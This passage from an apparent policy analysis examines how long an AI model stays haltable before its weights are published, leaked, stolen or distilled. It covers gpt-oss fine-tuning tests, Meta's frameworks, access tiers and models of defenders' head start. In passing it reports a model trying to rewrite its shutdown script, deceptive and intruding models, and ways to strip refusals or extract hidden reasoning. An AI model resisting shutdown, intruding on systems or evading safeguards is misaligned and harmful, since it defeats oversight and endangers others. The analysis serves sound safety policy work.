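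| Biology test | Human score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | 20% (experts) | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| Errors in published procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
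| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below |

The fine-tuned model had a lot of knowledge about biological threats but was worse than experts at fixing failed experiments. It also could not process images, which limited its use in a laboratory. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", and o3 beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the company's own biology tests. The gap was small, though, and on four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average.

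The researchers trained the model for hacking on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on harder ones. It scored three percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. The extra training barely helped, because most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, more than from gaps in hacking knowledge.

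OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two open-weight models released during testing, and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance those abilities. The comparison probably overstated the added risk, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned the competing models. The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison, whereas the "High" level did not change when rivals released new models.

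The method's outside reviewers were SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop the test of errors in published procedures from its thresholds. The reviewers thought the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought removing it would leave a major gap. gpt-oss fell short of experts on this test, among others, so the choice of tests affected the verdict.

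OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either field. The company published the weights on August 5, a little over three weeks after announcing the delay.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI based its release decision on a "moving target" and an internal framework, without outside oversight. The "moving target" objection applies to the comparison with other open-weight models but not to the "High" level. The oversight objection is stronger, because the outside reviewers could advise OpenAI but could not stop the release.

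### What OpenAI has published since

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content, but it has kept its leading models closed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) placed Astra at "Critical" for hacking, the level above "High", making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

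OpenAI offers Astra as a hosted model with stronger safeguards. If it applied the standard it used for gpt-oss, it could not publish Astra's weights, no matter how many months passed or how many rivals caught up.

### Why safeguards cannot lower the score

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further, it beat the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have measured the model's refusals and learned little about its knowledge.

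Attackers can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance, or by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. They can also avoid a refusal by wording a harmful request so that the model doesn't detect the harm. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing gap between how models behave with their safeguards and what they can do without them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

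A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights instead. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut the text it used from several biology datasets by about half. The cut made no visible difference in biology, where gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut.

Researchers are also working on training that makes models resist tampering and on "unlearning", which tries to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues report that critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker. A developer should not count either method as a reason to publish until it withstands worst-case fine-tuning.

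### Meta's thresholds and its closed models

Meta published its thresholds while it was still releasing its best models as open weights. The 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework* covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model rated "high" would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and Meta would not release it without first reducing the risk. A model rated "critical" would enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, and Meta would stop developing it.

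Outsiders could not see how Meta applied these ratings. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against the framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta launched its next leading model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

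On the day of the launch, Meta also replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control as a third area of risk. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as more rigorous.

Tests of Muse Spark found elevated chemical and biological risks, and Meta added safeguards before launch, according to PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, a machine-written summary. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. An approval that relies on safeguards in a hosted service does not carry over to published weights.

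Meta returned to open weights in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In September it had not decided whether to publish those of the stronger Muse Spark 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

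Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open on October 15, ten weeks after disclosing that one of its models, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another organisation's systems. The new open model has 816 billion parameters, compared with 30 billion for Glimmer, but Meta considers it weaker than Muse Wonder, which it had released three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

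Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers to another framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta announced that the model had met the framework's thresholds for release but did not state them in the announcement. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. The full report would therefore reach outsiders too late for them to use it to argue against publication.

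Meta also gave the open version extra safety training and reported strong safeguards. Those results are useful to ordinary users but are little help in judging what an attacker could do. Software for fine-tuning the model came out the same day, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). People can use such software to build products, but also to remove safety training.

If PulseAugur's summary is right, the original Muse Spark needed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in April, yet a later version qualified for open release in October. The possible explanations have very different implications for safety. Meta may have reduced the later model's dangerous knowledge, changed its thresholds or tests, or found in April that the risk was elevated but still low enough to allow publication.

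Commercial interests could also explain which models Meta keeps closed. Meta publishes small or older models and sells access to stronger ones, much as a company following a relative rule would. The clearest evidence that a threshold was working would be a test result that led Meta to withhold a model it wanted to publish.

Muse Spark Open also shows how a threshold decision can limit a later halt. Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. An order to hosting companies would not reach people running it at home.

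### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

A threshold can allow more options than publishing a model's weights or withholding them. In a paper dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues propose different kinds of access depending on how safe a model has proved to be. The power to halt the model would differ with each kind of access.

| Access | Models it would suit | What a halt would require |
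|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Most current models | Not possible once copies spread |
| Only verified researchers can download them | Models above a safety threshold that have clear scientific value | Every approved holder stops its copies, and none has leaked |
| Researchers use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights out of their hands | Models that researchers need to study but should not hold | The operator shuts down the sandbox |

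Verified access would work somewhat like UK Biobank, which gives medical data only to approved researchers and requires them to protect it. This would help with a halt because someone would know who has the weights and could contact them. But one careless or dishonest researcher could make the weights public. A sandbox avoids this, though it prevents some research and costs money to run.

Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access. They accept that keeping such models from most of the world may be the safest course.

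The scheme leaves the thresholds for government AI safety institutes to set, together with experts in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Until they agree on levels and tests, two developers could follow the scheme in good faith and put the same model in different tiers.

### How a threshold test can miss a danger

A test score depends on how hard the testers try. One simple reason is the number of attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

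1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has about a 21 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. OpenAI's main hacking score for gpt-oss counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The researchers estimated that 367 attempts would raise the score on professional puzzles to 75 percent. Hundreds of failures on a live network would probably alert its defenders, but an attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws can fail that often without alerting anyone.

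People can do more with published weights over time, even though the weights themselves don't change. Cheaper computing lets an attacker make more attempts, and better tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had tested gpt-oss with simple tools and small training sets that contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They cited earlier studies in which programs that divided a task among several AI agents improved performance. Such programs might help with the poor planning that held gpt-oss back.

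Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar weakness in Muse Spark, which handled many individual attack techniques but did not consistently combine them into longer operations. If a model already has the separate skills, a better program for coordinating them could take it past a threshold without any change to the weights.

A developer can leave room for this by publishing only if:

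S + G < T

The developer publishes the weights only if S + G < T, where S is the model's score after worst-case fine-tuning, G is an allowance for later gains, and T is the threshold. If T is 50 and S is 42, the developer publishes when G is 5 but not when G is 10. Nobody has a reliable way to choose G, because later gains depend on tools that do not exist yet. If G turns out to be too low, the developer can retest and withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights.

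Some dangers are not tested at all. In 2024 OpenAI's framework included the risk that a model might persuade individuals, but OpenAI tracked only three categories for gpt-oss: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The researchers did not test self-improvement with worst-case fine-tuning, because they judged the model far from "High" and thought a little extra training would not change that. They may well have been right, but they had less evidence for this judgement than for their judgements about biology and hacking.

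Experts can also disagree about which systems to test. Özcan and colleagues contrast two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools for biological design, such as those for engineering proteins, while the RAND Corporation examined general language models and was more alarmed. A developer relying only on the National Academies report might set no threshold for general language models.

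Loss of control is particularly hard to turn into a threshold. Worst-case fine-tuning works for biological risks because testers want to know the most that an attacker could get from the model. But testers could probably train almost any capable model to resist shutdown, and doing so would reveal little about whether the model resists without that training. They need to know how often it resists shutdown in ordinary use and after ordinary users have modified it.

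Developers have no agreed measure of loss-of-control risk. Meta's framework has included loss of control since April 2026, but the categories OpenAI tracked in its gpt-oss tests did not include it. Concordia measured how often DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 tried to rewrite its shutdown script, but there is no accepted rate above which a developer must withhold a model.

Tests for even a well-studied danger can be inconclusive. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out, after extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods.

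A threshold rule has to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is below the threshold. Poor tests make publication easier if the developer may publish unless tests prove the model dangerous, but they keep the weights private if tests must first rule the danger out. The stricter rule is better for weights because a developer that waits can still publish later.

### How a threshold affects a halt

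For the most dangerous abilities, a fixed threshold preserves the ability to halt better than a delay or a relative rule. A delay ends, and the limit under a relative rule rises as rivals publish weights. A fixed threshold keeps the weights of any model above it on the developer's servers indefinitely, so a halt could still succeed even if detecting a danger and deciding what to do took a year.

A capability threshold alone does not delay the release of models that score below it. If the limit is 50, a developer may publish a model that scores 49 on the day it is tested, before any customer has used it. If the tests missed a fault, users will discover it when a halt is no longer possible. A developer could reduce this problem by also requiring a period of hosted use before release.

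A capability threshold offers protection only while every developer with a model above it withholds the weights. Suppose ten developers have such models, and each has a 95 percent chance of withholding the weights for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. In practice, once one developer published, the others would be more likely to follow.

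Developers already apply different thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. DeepSeek released it with minimal constraints, although general scores do not prove that R1 was equally useful for making weapons. Within weeks of the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

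Companies anticipate this pressure in their own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that expects to lose customers to a less careful rival understandably wants that option. But if a developer raises its threshold each time a rival crosses it, the threshold is no longer fixed and depends on what rivals release.

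Suppose a developer had set its limit for hacking just below the level of Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably in AISI's tests, would have crossed that limit in November 2026. The developer could reasonably make an exception for a model that was no more dangerous than K3.1 Pro in any field and no easier to run, and keep the limit for anything stronger. If it abandoned the limit altogether, it would also give up the ability to halt models that no rival had yet matched.

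OpenAI's researchers warned in the gpt-oss paper that a series of small releases could bring open-weight models to "High" or "Critical" capability. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. More developers could then build a model above the threshold, and keeping a halt possible would depend on all of them withholding the weights.

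## How rival releases, leaks, theft and distillation shorten the window

A developer's own release rule, whether a delay, a comparison or a threshold, controls only one of the events that can close the haltable window. The window's length, W, is the shortest of four times:

W = min(time to own publication, time to a rival's publication, time to a leak, time to a theft)

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) shortens the window by helping a rival publish sooner. It does not appear in the formula because it leaves the original weights where they are.

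### A rival's open release

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and kept its weights private. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and claimed it performed "competitively" with Fable 5, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. Developers preferred K3 to Fable 5 for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

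Anyone could download K3 from July 27, so the window for front-end coding closed 48 days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic could not have kept it open, whatever it did with its own weights. The window for hacking stayed open longer because K3 was much weaker at it.

K3 also limited what the US government's June order against Fable 5 could have achieved. If the order had stayed in force, people who wanted a comparable coding model could have downloaded K3 by the end of July.

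Anthropic itself had more than 48 days, because it had the model before customers did. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) assume for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February, 114 days before the launch. Anthropic's whole window would then be 162 days, about 70 percent of which would have passed before the public could use the model. The gap between the end of training and release was even longer for OpenAI's GPT-4, at 218 days.

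### Leaks during restricted access

In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Stability AI had planned to publish them anyway, but the leak cut short the period in which it could still have decided not to.

In February 2023, Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating.

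The risk grows with the number of people who hold the weights. If 100 people hold them and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

Solaiman, whose paper describes the Stable Diffusion leak, calls restricted downloads unreliable as a technical control because researchers share files within their own circles. Solaiman still considers the restriction worthwhile because it makes the model harder to obtain. But an emergency halt requires more than a restriction that most people respect.

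### Theft

In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case suggests that insiders are a risk, but it is only indirect evidence about the theft of weights, which are much larger than most confidential documents. A file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, so a company that monitors large outgoing transfers has some chance of noticing.

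Criminals already steal access to closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that took AI access keys from the companies it broke into and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider can cut off this kind of access by cancelling the key, but it has no similar way to disable stolen weights.

Theft is also harder to notice than a leak. A thief who wants an advantage has good reason to keep the weights secret, so a developer could shut down its service and wrongly believe it had stopped every copy. However, a secret theft gives the capability to only one group, so shutting down the hosted service would still stop everyone else, which it couldn't do after a public leak.

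### Distillation from a hosted model

To distil a hosted model, a developer sends it many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The most useful material is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the original text.

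Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to covert distillation by rivals, which breaks its terms of service. It reports that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and software tool use, with fewer exchanges than the rivals had collected. It also found that dangerous abilities in biology and hacking can carry over even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens may not stop a distilled model from getting better at biology.

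Any rule that requires a period of hosted use before publication also gives rivals time to collect training data from the hosted model, and they start quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax switched its collection to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Restricting access helps. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public could not use.

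One company's safeguards may only send distillers to other models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect hacking data from Anthropic's Fable 5 but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards weaker. GLM-5.3 was still strong at hacking when it was released.

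### The evidence about Kimi K3

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had set up a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026).

AI researchers said there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

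Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness World Record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But July 1 was the day Anthropic restored Fable 5. The model had already been available for about three days in June, so Moonshot could have used it for around 18 days before K3's launch. That is far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it may be long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, when a model already has most of its abilities.

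Better evidence came in September, when Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. In February, it had attributed 3.4 million to the company. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

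Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but its claims about the company have some independent support. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers from seven institutions showed how to recover hidden reasoning by replaying it to a weaker model, and that their work suggested Moonshot may have obtained reasoning from American models.

None of this ties K3 to Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it found targeted its Opus models, and names Fable as a target only in its account of Z.ai. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the specific accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which states that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model." Their account of Moonshot lists the models it allegedly used, but includes no logs or samples that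 outsiders could check. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

K3's weak hacking scores add little evidence of distillation, though The Decoder considers them a sign of it. Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill, and Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain hacking ability even from answers that contain little about hacking.

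There is good evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, mostly from Opus models, but the claim about Fable 5 rests on the government's statement alone. How much time Moonshot saved matters more for a halt. The agencies say that distillation makes development times "significantly shorter", but they don't give a number of months in their summary.

### The chance that the window stays open

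A simple model shows how the routes combine. Suppose each route closes the window at a constant yearly rate and the routes are independent. A rate of 3.0 means three such events a year on average, or one every four months. The chance that a route with rate r has not closed the window after t years is exp(−r × t). For the window to be open, every route must have failed to close it, so the chances multiply and the rates add:

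chance the window is still open = exp(−(sum of rates) × t)

If the yearly rates were 3.0 for a rival release, 0.2 for theft and 0.1 for a leak, they would add up to 3.3. The chance that none of these had happened after six months would then be exp(−3.3 × 0.5), or about 19 percent. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative case | Sum of rates | Chance the window is open after six months |
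|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 3.3 | 19% |
| No theft or leaks | 3.0 | 22% |
| Half as many rival releases | 1.8 | 41% |
| Theft and leaks only | 0.3 | 86% |

Perfect security raises the chance by only three percentage points, because a rival's release is the first event in about 91 percent of cases (3.0 divided by 3.3). Halving the rate of rival releases raises it far more. Distillation matters partly because preventing it could slow rivals.

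The last row applies when the danger is a fault in one company's model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. A rival's release does not prevent an emergency halt of that model. Security then matters much more, because the developer can lose control of the model before publishing its weights only through theft or leaks.

With all three routes, a halt that takes one month has about a 76 percent chance of finishing in time, compared with about 33 percent for one that takes four months.

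### When one developer's delay matters

The same model gives the average time that a developer gains by waiting D years instead of publishing at once, where R is the sum of the other rates:

average gain = (1 − exp(−R × D)) / R

With R at 3.3, a six-month delay keeps the window open for an average of 2.9 months. Extending the delay to a year adds only 17 days on average, because someone else has usually closed the window within the first six months. For a fault in one model, with R at 0.3, the same extension adds almost five months.

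A delay is therefore most valuable when the developer would be the first to publish the capability and no rival is close. If rival releases average 0.5 a year, and the rates of theft and leaks stay the same, a six-month delay gains about five months on average. If several rivals are nearly ready and the rate is 12 a year, it gains about one month.

Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models in the British and American hacking tests, so Moonshot was well placed to keep that level of ability haltable, but only briefly. By August 21, 25 days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Cloutier and colleagues were discussing GLM-5.3 as an open model. If Z.ai had still released GLM-5.3 when it did, a six-month delay by Moonshot would have kept K3's level of hacking ability out of downloadable weights for less than four extra weeks.

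The developer of the second-best open-weight model has even less influence over when a capability becomes available, because delaying its own release may gain no time. The delay can still prevent accidents caused by faults in that model.

### Where the constant-rate model misleads

If Moonshot had delayed K3, Z.ai might have changed its own schedule. The release of K3 may have pushed Z.ai to publish GLM-5.3 sooner, in which case a delay would have gained more time than the simple calculation suggests. Z.ai could also have hurried to take the lead while K3 was delayed, and the delay would then have gained less. The model treats rivals' release dates as set by chance, so it leaves out both effects.

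The routes also affect one another. A thief may later leak stolen weights, and several companies that distil the same closed model may catch up with it at about the same time. A single closed model could therefore lead to a cluster of releases after a quiet period.

A constant rate is particularly unrealistic just after a closed model launches, when a rival that was behind still needs time to catch up. Suppose instead that no rival can publish an equal model for two months, and that rival releases then come at a rate of 6 a year. The average wait for a rival is still four months, but the chances change:

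| Time after launch | No rival release yet, constant rate of 3.0 | No rival release yet, two-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% | 100% |
| 6 months | 22% | 14% |

With a head start, a quick halt is safer than the constant-rate model suggests, and a slow one is less likely to succeed.

The rates also change from year to year. Cloutier and colleagues found that with each new generation, open models took about half as long as before to match the first leading closed model. Most recently, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. If that trend continued, the rate of rival releases would keep rising. But limits on access to advanced chips and new protections against distillation may push Moonshot's Kimi K4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). A developer that based its delay on mid-2026 releases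 could then have more time than expected, at least until one of those models came out.

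## What the waiting period is used for and what it costs

Withholding a model's weights may gain only a few weeks or months before a rival publishes an equally capable model. How much that time is worth depends on what people get done in it and who has to go without the model.

### Access for selected defenders

The usual plan is to let defenders use the model first. In cybersecurity, defenders include companies that maintain operating systems and browsers, volunteers who maintain free software, and operators of hospitals and water plants. They use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally good model.

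In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies kept the weights, so they could still withdraw the models. Giving defenders copies of the weights would let them work in private, but every extra holder increases the risk of a leak.

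After someone finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and send it out, and then customers have to install it. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which checks reports of flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can act on them. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports, but that the announcement gave no figures for repair times.

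Commey would tie publication to milestones such as tested repairs, protected systems, coverage of the free software that other programs depend on, and help for organisations that cannot install repairs on their own. These milestones measure preparation better than a number of months does, but the plan still needs a deadline, which a board could extend if defenders miss a named milestone.

Defenders have little time to prepare. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wrote, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that the companies expected this window to last only months. Sixty-nine days after the letter, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. A hospital that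 began preparing on the day of the letter had just over two months before anyone could download a model that capable.

Wider access helps more defenders but also lets more people misuse the model. Thinking Machines suggests widening access in steps, from monitored use through an API to fine-tuning on the developer's servers, and vetting defenders along the way. The company adds that the steps have to follow quickly, because lessons from an old model become less useful as AI improves.

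### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey uses a model to compare four policies for a finished AI system that could help both attackers and defenders, and distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

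| Policy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and offers hosted or restricted use |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes the weights on a set date |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with training to refuse harmful requests |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards |

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before sophisticated adversaries obtain an equivalent model and before the public gets the weights. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate of m per year, adversaries obtain an equivalent at a rate of s per year, and the window lasts t years. If the two are independent:

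chance that defenders finish first = (m / (m + s)) × (1 − exp(−(m + s) × t))

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if the model were never released publicly, and the second is the chance that someone wins it before the window ends.

Commey works through a case with m = 0.5, s = 4 and t = 1, meaning that defenders take two years on average, adversaries take three months, and the window lasts a year. The first factor is 0.5 / 4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is 1 − exp(−4.5), or about 0.989. Their product is about 0.110, so defenders have an 11 percent chance of a head start even with a year's delay.

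Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Change to Commey's case | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The window lasts six months | 10% |
| The window lasts two years | 11% |
| Adversaries take six months on average | 18% |
| Defenders take one year on average | 20% |
| Defenders take three months on average | 50% |

Doubling the waiting period to a year achieves almost nothing, because adversaries usually have an equivalent model long before the year ends. Defenders would gain much more from working faster. The three-month lag in this case is close to that of recent open-weight models such as Kimi K3, so a developer that wants to give defenders a head start should probably put more effort into getting repairs installed than into lengthening the delay.

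The formula describes one typical deployment, but some defenders will finish in a week, others never will, and a repair may not work. Commey also leaves out the chance that a selected defender leaks the model.

### Who goes without the model

Withholding weights can delay defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries obtain an equivalent model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After a year of controlled access, about 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have one. Publishing the weights at that point would help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries.

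Publication would also help opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of these attackers there are, how much damage they would do, and how useful the model is to attackers and to defenders. If the model helps an attacker five times as much as a defender, publication can favour attackers even when most of them already have an equivalent model.

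The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a small example of defenders needing open weights. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial hosted models, which refused the requests because they contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on machines they controlled, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

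Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before. If it had waited six months to publish the weights, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model or persuade a provider to lift its safeguards. Nobody has tested how much worse an older model would have done.

Defenders could get the same protection without publication by arranging it in advance. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and emergency response teams keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. This works for organisations already on a list, but a small company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply.

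### How often each policy came out best

Commey compares the policies by scoring each one. The score is the total benefit of access minus the harm from attacks, with later years counting for less than earlier ones. Publishing the weights also adds a one-time penalty, because nobody can recall them.

Commey then calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, such as how quickly adversaries find an equivalent model and how much safeguards deter casual misuse. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent.

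These shares depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best in reality. Commey spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, without evidence that one value was more likely than another. With wider ranges, controlled access came out best in 32.3 percent of combinations, almost as often as safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. With narrower ranges, it came out best in only 7.7 percent.

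The patterns are more useful than the totals. Controlled access came out best in 2.5 percent of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Safeguarded open weights came out best more often when a large number of independent defenders produced better protection. So two people may disagree about publishing a model because they have different estimates of how many criminals would use it, or how many small organisations would use it to repair their software. Commey lists both among the quantities that nobody has measured.

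### What the model leaves out

Commey models the waiting period as time to prepare. The model does not include an emergency halt, in which someone discovers a danger during the wait and switches the AI off. The developer also commits to its policy and release date in advance, so it cannot cancel the release. The one-time cost represents the loss of the ability to recall the weights. In the main example, Commey sets this cost at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones.

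This affects how the model values a delay. In the main example, the best window lasts 1.72 years, which reduces the cost of losing recall from 0.38 to about 0.21. The reduction comes entirely from counting future losses for less. It would be the same if testers spent those 1.72 years examining the model every day or never looked at it. (Commey also cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed no window longer than two.)

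Modelling a halt would require the chance that someone finds a serious fault in time and the harm that stopping the AI would then prevent. Including these would favour the two policies that keep the weights private for a while, but there are no good estimates of by how much.

### A test case from cryptography
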